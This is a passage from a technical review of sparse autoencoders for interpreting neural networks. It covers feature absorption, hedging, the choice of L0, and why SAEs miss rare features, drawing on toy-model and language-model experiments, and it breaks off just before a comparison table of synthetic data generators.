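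The evidence from language models is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues specified a test in advance, using 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160m. They measured how often members of each family shared the same strongest latent. This should happen less often in families with a higher boundary, and the researchers required a correlation between the two of −0.6 or lower. They found +0.41. No other layer, estimation method or model they tried, including the larger Pythia-410m, reached the threshold.

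Zhang and colleagues attribute the positive correlation mostly to family size, because in a small family any one latent is more likely to be the strongest for a given member by chance. Correcting for this brought the correlations close to zero, so they no longer count against the formula, but they don't support it either. The test also used the size of the whole family instead of the number of active children, and it gave the SAE one noun at a time, the case where the formula says the parent latent is never the strongest.

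They then developed a second measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. They chose the details using the first set of families, then applied the measure unchanged to new ones. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction, and families of unrelated words did not reproduce them.

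Testing on new families makes this more convincing than a measure adjusted after the fact. But the correlations control for family size, so they mainly test whether families with more distinctive members have latents that are closer to those members. We might expect that pattern even without the formula, because a shared direction explains less when the members have less in common. The SAE also has a fixed number of active latents and no penalty λ, so the study can't show whether a real SAE has such a boundary or where it lies.

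## What goes wrong when features merely tend to occur together?

Most correlations in text are looser than the one between "short" and "starts with S". A French word usually appears with other French words, for example, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. Absorption depends on an implication that holds always or nearly always, so it doesn't cover these cases. Looser correlations can still distort an SAE by making some latents represent a common combination of features and others represent one feature plus part of another.

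### Latents for combinations

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Demian Till's argument that the L1 penalty rewards an SAE for merging features that often occur together. Their data has four features, which we can think of as two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (circle and square). Every sample contains one colour and one shape, and the four combinations are equally common. Colour and shape are therefore independent, but the two colours never occur together, and neither do the two shapes.

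The researchers trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues to compress these features into two dimensions. The network stored each set as an antipodal pair, with red opposite blue on one axis and circle opposite square on the other. They then trained SAEs with four latents on the compressed activations.

In the first experiment, the colour and shape in a sample always had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal between the axes. The SAEs mostly learned these diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red circle". Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any true features. The researchers also varied the learning rate and L1 coefficient over two orders of magnitude, but only one setting produced an SAE that mostly recovered the true features.

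The L1 penalty explains the preference, as it did for absorption. For a red circle with strength 1 in both features, a single diagonal latent adds √2 to the penalty, while separate latents add 2.

In the second experiment, the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Anders and colleagues found this surprising, but the penalty is still slightly lower on average for the diagonals. For a colour of strength a and a shape of strength b, the penalty is a + b with the true features and (a + b)/√2 + |a − b|/√2 with the diagonals, which equals √2 times the larger of a and b. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the true features and 0.94 for the diagonals.

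Commenters on the post questioned whether this was a failure. One saw it as a success because the SAE had found four directions that could represent all the data. The commenter pointed out that the researchers had chosen the original axes arbitrarily, and that other perpendicular axes describe the same plane equally well. Anders replied that rotated features would be a problem in a language model, where an SAE might have separate latents for "the" in several contexts, and researchers might not be able to recover a feature for "the" from them.

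The commenter's argument works for the first experiment, where "red circle" describes the data at least as well as "red" and "circle" do. It is weaker for the second, because the two strengths vary independently along the original axes but not along the diagonals. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can use this independence to find the original axes. An SAE's loss contains only the reconstruction error and the sum of activations, so it doesn't measure whether the features are independent.

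In a third experiment, 75% of samples contained only a colour or only a shape, so most of the data lay directly on the true axes. The SAEs found the true features more often, but not reliably. With uniform strengths, the average penalty would now be 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. The true features were therefore the better solution under the training objective, and the SAEs that missed them had presumably stopped at a local minimum. Many SAEs in the first experiment had also missed the best solution, and Till wrote in the comments that he suspected such tiny models get stuck easily.

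By the same calculation, the true features have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of samples contain only one feature. Two colours and two shapes are also unusual in giving as many combinations as features, whereas ten colours and ten shapes would give 100 combinations but only 20 features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are large, except perhaps for pairs that nearly always occur together.

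### One latent for two features

The SAEs in those experiments had enough latents for all the features. With too few latents, minimizing reconstruction error can cause an SAE to mix features even without a sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect. A latent that reconstructs several features imperfectly can have a lower squared error than one that reconstructs a single feature perfectly and ignores the rest.

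The parent and child from the earlier absorption example show how this works. The parent p occurs alone in 15% of samples and with its child c in 5%. Their directions are perpendicular, and each feature has strength 1. This time the SAE has only one latent. It has no bias, and it encodes and decodes with the same unit vector, at an angle θ from p towards c.

If only the parent is present, the squared error is sin²θ. If both are present, it is 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is therefore

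0.15 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest when

tan 2θ = 2(0.05)/0.15

which gives an angle of about 17°.

| Angle from the parent | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the parent's direction) | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 17° | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| 45° (an equal mixture) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.075 |

Tilting the latent adds a small error on the common samples and removes more than half of the error on the rarer ones. The average error falls by 30%, even though the latent no longer matches either feature.

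Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on similar data, in which the parent occurred in 25% of samples and the child in a fifth of those. The child's component in the latent was about a quarter as large as the parent's. The formula gives a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies, close to the trained SAE's, although that SAE also had a bias and an L1 penalty.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the child occurs only with the parent, and including it never makes the latent fire on additional samples. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for parents and children in the same 3:1 ratio as in the table, and the minimum didn't move when they added an L1 penalty. When the child accompanied the parent in three quarters of the parent's samples, the minimum moved closer to an equal mixture, to about 40° according to the formula.

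### Positive, negative and zero correlation

If the two features keep their overall frequencies of 20% and 5% but occur independently, the best latent without a bias still tilts by about 4°. This is because feature strengths are never negative, so the average activation contains some of both features. A decoder bias, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction, can supply the second feature's average strength of 0.05. The remainder averages zero whether or not the first feature is present, so including the second feature in the latent would only add error.

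Chanin and colleagues observed this with two independent features that fired in 25% and 20% of samples. The latent matched the first feature without mixing in the second. The decoder bias contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to its firing probability, so it wrongly represented that feature as always present at low strength.

The same reasoning gives a rule for correlated features. Suppose the latent fires whenever feature A is present, and feature B has no latent. The best guess for B's strength is P(B | A) when the latent fires and P(B | not A) when it doesn't. The bias can supply P(B | not A), so the latent adds the difference, P(B | A) − P(B | not A). The table applies this rule to the experiments in *Feature Hedging*.

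| Relation between A and B | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Difference | What the latent for A learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | A plus some B, if the L1 penalty was low |
| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some B |
| B implies A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | A plus some B |

The L1 penalty can prevent mixing only when the features are positively correlated but neither implies the other. A latent for A that includes some of B also fires when B is present alone, which raises the penalty. The latent mixed the two features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and matched A at 0.1. When the features are anticorrelated, the latent includes a negative component of B, which doesn't cause extra firing, so a stronger penalty had no effect. *Feature hedging*, the blog post that preceded the paper, added the exception for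 positive correlation in an April 2025 correction.

Chanin and colleagues then gave the SAE two latents, one for each feature, and it recovered both true features perfectly, whether they were positively correlated or anticorrelated. For the positive correlation, they used the same low L1 coefficient that had allowed mixing before. So the error required a shortage of latents as well as correlation. This result doesn't extend to hierarchical features, because the sparsity penalty would cause absorption even with two latents.

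The features in these experiments fire in 5% to 25% of samples, far more often than most SAE latents. For rare features, the rule gives very different results for positive and negative correlation. If A and B each fire on 0.1% of tokens and never together, the latent for A should contain only about −0.001 of B. Even 10,000 such components in nearly perpendicular directions would have a combined length of about 0.1, compared with 1 for A itself. Toy models with common features therefore probably exaggerate the harm from anticorrelation.

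Positive correlation can do more harm. In the earlier 15-language example, two French features each fire on 10% of French tokens and never elsewhere. If only one of them has a latent, that latent should contain about 0.09 of the other. A hundred such French features without latents would together add a component of length about 0.9, nearly as large as the latent's own feature. A separate latent for French in general could supply most of this component, so the amount of mixing depends on which general features the SAE has already captured.

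### Evidence from language models

Researchers can't compare a language model's latents with its true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing one.

They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. For each old latent, they measured how much of the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions lay in the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions. They subtracted the result for 64 random directions and called the average over the old latents the hedging degree. They used the decoder because absorption mainly changes a parent's encoder.

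Hedging varied most clearly with the number of latents. For SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was much higher with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider SAEs, though it remained above zero even with 65,536. The layer made little difference, and a very low L0 somewhat increased hedging in *BatchTopK* SAEs. L1 SAEs had a lower hedging degree than BatchTopK ones, perhaps because the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features.

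The positive scores are weaker evidence than the pattern. Random directions may set too low a baseline, because a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Both the new latents and ordinary changes during training would tend to lie in the high-variance directions, so their overlap could exceed the baseline without any hedging. The score also depends on the number of added latents, and it kept rising until there were about 250.

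In a smaller test, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in those links and in links to other kinds of files. A pair like this should cause hedging, although one example doesn't show how often hedging happens.

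### Too few active latents

The toy SAE with two latents recovered both features. But most SAEs also limit how many latents can fire on an input, and a limit that is too strict can cause the same mixing even in a wide enough SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with SAEs that had exactly one latent for each feature.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features.

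When the correlation was −0.4, the latents mixed in negative components of other features. They did not mix features when the correlation was zero, even though the L0 was still too low. The mixing grew as the L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

In a larger example with 50 randomly correlated features and a true L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature when its L0 was also 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed, but many were correct. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post with a similar 20-feature experiment, suggests that a high L0 lets the SAE reconstruct the data perfectly in many ways, so it need not learn the true features.

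At a low L0, by contrast, the wrong latents reconstruct the data better than the correct ones. With an L0 of 5 on the 50-feature data, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, even though their latents barely resembled the features.

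This undermines a common way to compare SAE designs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs best at each L0. By that measure, an SAE with all the right features could rank below one with none of them. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the same criticism, noting that SAEs with cleaner latents have higher reconstruction error below the true L0.

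Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct solution is unstable when L0 is too low. Suppose features i and j are both present, but only the latent for i can activate. Adding a small amount ε of feature j to that latent then reduces the error in proportion to ε. In other samples the addition raises the error, but only in proportion to ε², so a small enough ε always lowers the average error.

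The proof covers SAEs that encode and decode with the same weights and have no bias. It requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so it implies mixing even between independent features, which the trained SAEs didn't show. The paper also says that the argument explains negative mixing between anticorrelated features, but the reduction in error depends on the product of two positive strengths, so the proof only supports positive mixing. The decoder bias probably accounts for the difference between the proof and the trained SAEs, as it did with a single latent. Once the bias supplies each feature's average, mixing depends on whether two features occur together more or less often than they would if they were independent.

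### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test for it based on the SAE's decoder directions. Latents that contain part of the same feature should resemble one another. For example, two latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.09 with each other. The researchers therefore train SAEs with different L0 values, calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents in each, and look for the L0 where this average is lowest.

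With the 50 synthetic features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed near 11 when the researchers made the feature directions overlap by using only 40 dimensions. When an SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the true L0 of the 25 most common features. Even at that value, the latents contained parts of the 25 missing features, so choosing a suitable L0 didn't make up for having too few latents.

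For language models, the researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and checked the test against more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier can detect labelled concepts using only a few latents. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, the average similarity had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, and the sharp rise in similarity began just below that.

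The researchers estimated that the right L0 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The SAEs that Li and colleagues and Bussmann and colleagues used at that layer had an L0 of about 40, which is much too sparse by that estimate. This would affect the evidence on how real features occur, because mixed latents distort counts of which features fire and which fire together.

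But a single L0 may not suit every latent. At layer 12, most latents had weaker projections onto typical activations at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very strong projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. In the toy experiments, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

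The researchers describe the test as better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. Its main theoretical weakness is that it assumes true features are perpendicular, apart from random overlap. Networks can give related features overlapping directions, as they did for the months and other correlated words. An SAE that recovered those directions accurately would have a higher average similarity than one that made them artificially perpendicular.

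Low similarity between latents also doesn't prove that they match features, because in the colour and shape experiments the diagonal directions are as perpendicular as the true ones. Anders and colleagues added the average absolute cosine similarity to the training loss, as Till had suggested, but the SAEs still either learned the diagonals or ended up with several latents pointing in the same direction. The agreement with sparse probing matters because it is the only evidence on language models that doesn't depend on the geometry of the latents.

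### How hedging and absorption differ

Hedging and absorption can both add part of one feature to another feature's latent. Chanin and colleagues attributed absorption to the pressure for sparsity, whereas hedging comes from reconstruction error. The table compares the two for an SAE with a latent that is supposed to detect feature A.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Rewards for using fewer or weaker activations | Reconstruction error when too few latents exist or can fire |
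| Relation between features | B implies A, at least nearly always | Any positive or negative correlation |
| Effect on A's latent | Fails to fire, or fires weakly, when B is present | Contains a positive or negative component of B |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in different ways | Change in similar ways |
| Effect of adding latents | Usually worse | Better |

The last row of the table points to a practical problem in choosing an SAE's width. A wider SAE has latents for more features, so it is less likely to mix them, but it also has more latents for specific features, and these can absorb general latents. A narrower SAE reduces this absorption but is more likely to mix features.

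*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reported that using the same weights to encode and decode prevented absorption in toy models. But in *Broken Latents*, Chanin and Till reported that SAEs with shared weights still showed absorption or something similar on Gemma 2 2B. They found the same failure in toy models with fewer latents than features. The latent in the one-latent example also tilted towards the child feature despite shared weights.

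Matryoshka SAEs make a similar trade, because the smaller nested SAEs that protect general latents from absorption have no latents for many features. The smallest one in Bussmann and colleagues' test on Gemma had 2,048 latents, and ordinary SAEs of that size had a high hedging degree. The low absorption rate in that test therefore doesn't show that the general latents were free of hedging.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging, which adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder, against absorption, which subtracts some. They multiplied the loss of each smaller SAE by a coefficient β. A large β favoured hedging, and a small one favoured absorption. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the two effects nearly cancelled at β = 0.25.

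The balance was less exact when the children had different frequencies. With children that accompanied the parent in 2%, 20% and 50% of its samples, the best single coefficient was about 0.17. At that value, the parent's latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly suppressed by the rarest. A separate coefficient for each latent might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

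The researchers tested a balanced Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 32,768 latents and five nested levels. They weighted each level's loss at a fixed fraction of the next larger level's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of whether latents separate different concepts, and the absorption rate remained low. Scores on a second test of separation, which should have measured much the same thing, were better at larger fractions, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

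Correcting L0 may avoid this trade-off. In a reply to a comment on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, its author says that the right L0 should always improve an SAE of a given width and shouldn't make absorption worse. This is consistent with the finding that sparser SAEs on language models have higher absorption rates, and with the absorption in the earlier BatchTopK toy experiment, where L0 was slightly too low.

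However, the similarity test can't distinguish between the two problems. If several children absorb the same parent, their latents all contain the parent's direction. With full absorption and equal strengths, any two of these latents have a cosine similarity of 1/2. The sharp rise in similarity at low L0 in Gemma and Llama could therefore come partly from absorption. The toy experiments behind the test had correlated features but no strict hierarchy, so they don't show how much each effect would contribute.

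## What changes when some features are much rarer than others?

Unequal frequency is easy to confuse with correlation because a hierarchy always involves both. A child feature occurs only with its parent, and it must be rarer than the parent, since otherwise the two would always occur together. Independent features can also differ in frequency, and experiments on them show what frequency does by itself.

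A small difference in frequency may do no harm. In Chanin and colleagues' first absorption experiment, the SAE recovered all four independent features even though one was five times as common as the others. Differences in language models are much larger. On Ayonrinde's curve, the hundredth most common latent fires about 90 times as often as the ten-thousandth.

### One rare feature among five

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five independent, equally important features in two dimensions. When every feature fires in 5% of samples, the feature directions form a regular pentagon. They then changed how often one feature fired. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. Once it fired in about 2% of samples, making it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to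 two antipodal pairs. The four common features formed these pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare one.

The earlier loss formulas help explain the switch. If the common features fire with probability p and the rare one with probability q, two antipodal pairs have a combined loss of 2p²/3, and leaving out the rare fifth feature adds q/3 − q²/4. With p at 0.05, the total falls from about 0.018 to 0.008 as q falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The pentagon's loss falls less, because its four common features keep interfering with one another however rare the fifth becomes.

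Elhage and colleagues plotted the loss of both arrangements and found that the curves cross, so the change is abrupt. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

The factor of 2.5 applies only to this tiny network, but a similar trade-off should exist in larger ones. Suppose features i and j have directions of length 1 with a positive dot product d, and the network has no bias. Whenever i fires alone, the readout of j is too high, and the reverse happens when j fires alone. For rare features with strengths between 0 and 1, this adds about

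(pᵢ + pⱼ)d²/3

to the loss. The same overlap therefore costs 50 times as much between two features that fire in 5% of samples as between two that fire in 0.1%.

A rare feature is worth storing only if it overlaps little with common ones. Suppose features i and j fire with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and their directions overlap by d. Storing j reduces the error by about pⱼ/3, while interference adds about (pᵢ + pⱼ)d²/3, so storing j is worthwhile only if d² is less than pⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). For two equally common features, d can be as large as 0.71. If i fires in 5% of samples and j in 0.1%, the limit is 0.14. We would therefore expect a network to keep its common features nearly perpendicular and to crowd its rare ones together or leave them out.

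### Power-law frequencies

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found roughly this arrangement. They used the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues with 1,000 or 10,240 independent features, whose firing probabilities mostly followed a power law, pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α. Each sample had one active feature on average. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented only the most common features. When they reversed it, so that training pulled every feature's vector towards length 1, the networks represented all of the features.

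In the first kind of network, the loss comes almost entirely from the missing features and is proportional to their total firing probability. If α is above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. If α is 1.2, doubling m would reduce the loss by only 13%.

In the second kind, the features fall into two groups. The more common features have directions slightly longer than 1, and their squared overlaps average about 1/m, close to the theoretical minimum. A space of m dimensions can hold about m²/2 such features, or 5,000 in 100 dimensions. The rarer features have shorter directions and larger overlaps.

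The total loss of these networks falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The exponent depends on the frequencies only when α is above about 1.5. It then becomes 2(α − 1), as we would expect if most of the loss came from features beyond the first m²/2.

Liu and colleagues compared the toy model with four families of language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so the toy model predicts that loss will fall as 1/m. After allowing for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, they estimated an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The squared overlaps between the language models' output directions for different tokens also fell roughly as 1/m.

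The overlaps are weak evidence, since randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are also a special set of features. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so m²/2 is about 295,000, far more than its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but a model may have many more features than tokens in its middle layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accepts that the token measurements support an account of the output matrix, but not that they identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

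*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for training time. Without superposition, how fast the toy network's loss fell depended on the data's statistics, but with superposition the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time regardless of those statistics. Both results concern the total loss, which can behave the same way under very different feature frequencies even though rare features fare worse than common ones.

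### How good reconstruction can hide missing features

Total loss is also a poor guide to what an SAE has recovered. Suppose there are 100 independent features with perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. The most common feature fires in 10% of samples, the second in 5%, the third in 3.3%, and so on down to 0.1% for the hundredth. A feature that fires with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the total variance of the activations.

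| Features by rank | Firing probability | Share of features | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10% to 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 11 to 50 | 0.9% to 0.2% | 40% | 31% |
| 51 to 100 | 0.2% to 0.1% | 50% | 14% |

An SAE that recovered only the ten most common features would explain 55% of the variance, and one that missed the rarer half would still explain 86%. If all the features were equally common, these figures would be 10% and 50%. The effect grows with the number of features, so with 10,000 features following the same curve, the most common tenth would explain 76% of the variance.

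### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with equal and unequal feature frequencies. The data has 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 are active in each sample. Feature strengths vary moderately around 1. In one version, every feature fires in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the firing probabilities follow a log-uniform distribution, in which every factor of ten is equally likely, and range from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000.

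Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. For each true feature, the researchers found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with it. For one of the designs, they counted a match only if the similarity was above 0.8. The best match among 3,200 random directions would be only about 0.35.

| | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
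| Features recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Explained variance of the first three designs | About 67% | About 71% |

When some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features and missed the long tail of rare ones. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

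TopK also had an explained variance of about 71% on this data, although it recovered about five times as many features as the others. This is less surprising given that the most common 8% of features account for about 54% of the variance, and the most common 43% for over 98%. Together, the features TopK missed could therefore account for as little as 1.5% of the variance.

The test with equal frequencies was misleading about TopK, which seemed to have solved the problem. It did show that the other three designs failed, since they recovered almost none of the features while still explaining 67% of the variance. Unequal frequencies improved recovery for those three, presumably because the most common features were now about ten times as common as before and easier to pick out.

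Reconstruction can look good when recovery is poor because some features are rarer than others, but also because the features are very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 19 other active features add noise of about 0.4 to the readout of a feature with strength 1. Many combinations of wrong directions can then rebuild an activation reasonably well.

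The rare features also fire less often than they would under Zipf's law. The rarest half of Korznikov and colleagues' features account for only 0.7% of all firing, whereas the rarest half of 3,200 features would account for 8% under a power law with an exponent of −1. The true frequencies of the rarest features in language models are uncertain, so the 7% to 9% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how many features SAEs recover from those models.

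TopK's advantage may not carry over to real language models either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions where they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random starting values. Some of these versions were competitive on standard tests, and they concluded that TopK's success on the synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup.

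### Why SAEs miss rare features

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the missing features to the reconstruction objective, which favours common ones. This explanation is clearly right when an SAE has too few latents, because giving a latent to a feature that fires in 1% of samples removes ten times as much error as giving it to an equally strong feature that fires in 0.1%.

It is less obvious why an SAE would miss a rare feature when it has a latent for every feature, as it did in their test. A latent for a rare feature reduces the error less often, but it also uses up the sparsity budget less often, so rarity alone is not a reason to leave the feature out. In crowded data, an SAE might still do better to use a spare latent for a frequent combination of common features. It might also not have learned the rare feature yet.

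Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analyse the second possibility. If a feature doesn't overlap with others, its latent's decoder direction improves only on samples where the latent fires. With ordinary gradient descent, the remaining error after training time t is proportional to

e^(−ηρt)

where η is the learning rate and ρ is the firing probability. A feature that fires in 0.01% of samples therefore takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one that fires in 10%.

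For K features whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent −α, the slowest part of the decoder takes at least K^α times as long to learn as the fastest. With 16,384 features and an α of 1, the factor is at least 16,384. Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that enlarges updates for parameters with small gradients. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the lower bound falls to K^(α/2), or 128 in this example. Both results assume that the correct latents already fire, so they leave out the difficulty of detecting a feature that the SAE has barely learned.

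Vafaii and colleagues propose a learning rule that divides out the effect of feature frequency. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the model then learns rare and common features at the same rate. They use this rule in a model called BeFOND, which also replaces the SAE's encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents suppress one another.

On *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, BeFOND used 16,384 latents for 16,384 features and detected the rarest quarter of them more accurately than the other designs tested, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. It also recovered feature directions better, and with fewer decoder updates, than separately tuned versions that used ordinary gradients.

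This suggests that SAEs miss rare features partly because of how they are trained, and that a better learning rule can recover some of them. However, BeFOND changes both how the SAE infers which latents are active and how it learns their directions. The benchmark's features are also correlated, so comparing BeFOND with other designs doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. BeFOND also takes more compute to run because of its repeated calculations.

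### Rare concepts in language models

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a clear link between how often a concept appears in text and whether an SAE has a latent for it. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for latents that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They also counted how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

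Common concepts nearly always had their own latent, while rare ones usually didn't. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever fired. The largest SAE had about 12 million such latents, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion such latents to have a 50% chance of including one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

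The Anthropic researchers tentatively suggested Zipf's law as an explanation. If the Nth most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/N, and SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, then the threshold for an SAE that learns N features should also be proportional to 1/N. This result fits both a shortage of latents and slow learning, because the larger SAEs would need more data to learn their rarer features.

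A language model can have a concept that its SAE has no latent for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The SAE might still represent some of the missing boroughs through combinations of broader latents, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Later evidence points the same way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs of birds that people had labelled with visible attributes, and reports failing to find a latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching latent showed the attribute. This is a single example from an image model, but the labels give the concept's frequency without relying on the SAE.

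Frequency also seems to affect whether an SAE learns the same feature in different training runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should pay more attention to this consistency, reports that more common features are more reproducible, and that this relation becomes stronger as the SAE gets larger. So although a wide SAE may contain more latents for rare features, those latents are less likely to reappear in another run.

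More latents don't always improve results much on tests of usefulness. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Vafaii and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 16,000 to 524,000. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on 50 million tokens improved by only about 0.6 percentage points at detecting labelled concepts with a single latent, while BeFOND improved by 1.8 points. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would appear about 50 times in that much text, so slow learning could explain the difference. But the labelled concepts weren't chosen for being rare, and the test doesn't show that BeFOND's extra latents captured rare features.

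Another option is to change the SAE's training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs to capture the rare concepts of a particular domain. Training on text from that domain would make its features more common, as with French features in a French corpus. It could also help show whether a concept's frequency matters for the language model, the SAE or both. The Anthropic researchers couldn't tell, because their SAEs learned from text much like the model's own training data. If a specialised SAE finds a feature that a general one missed in the same model, the model had already learned that feature.

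## How do newer generators build in correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequency?

Most of the synthetic experiments described so far add one kind of structure to the data, such as a small hierarchy or a range of frequencies. Features in language models are probably correlated, hierarchical and unequal in frequency all at once, so some researchers have built generators that combine these properties. In 2022, the year Elhage and colleagues published their toy model, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture used correlated features with unequal frequencies in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an SAE trained only to reconstruct its input sparsely would also recover the true features.

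Other researchers built generators for other purposes. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried to train networks in which each neuron responds to a single feature. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs in parallel and rewarded them for learning similar latents. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) asked whether an SAE's encoder is too simple to work out which features are active. *Position* used several generators to study why SAEs learn different latents in different training runs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequency in a standard benchmark, which Vafaii and colleagues used to test BeFOND.

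The table compares these generators with two from earlier sections.

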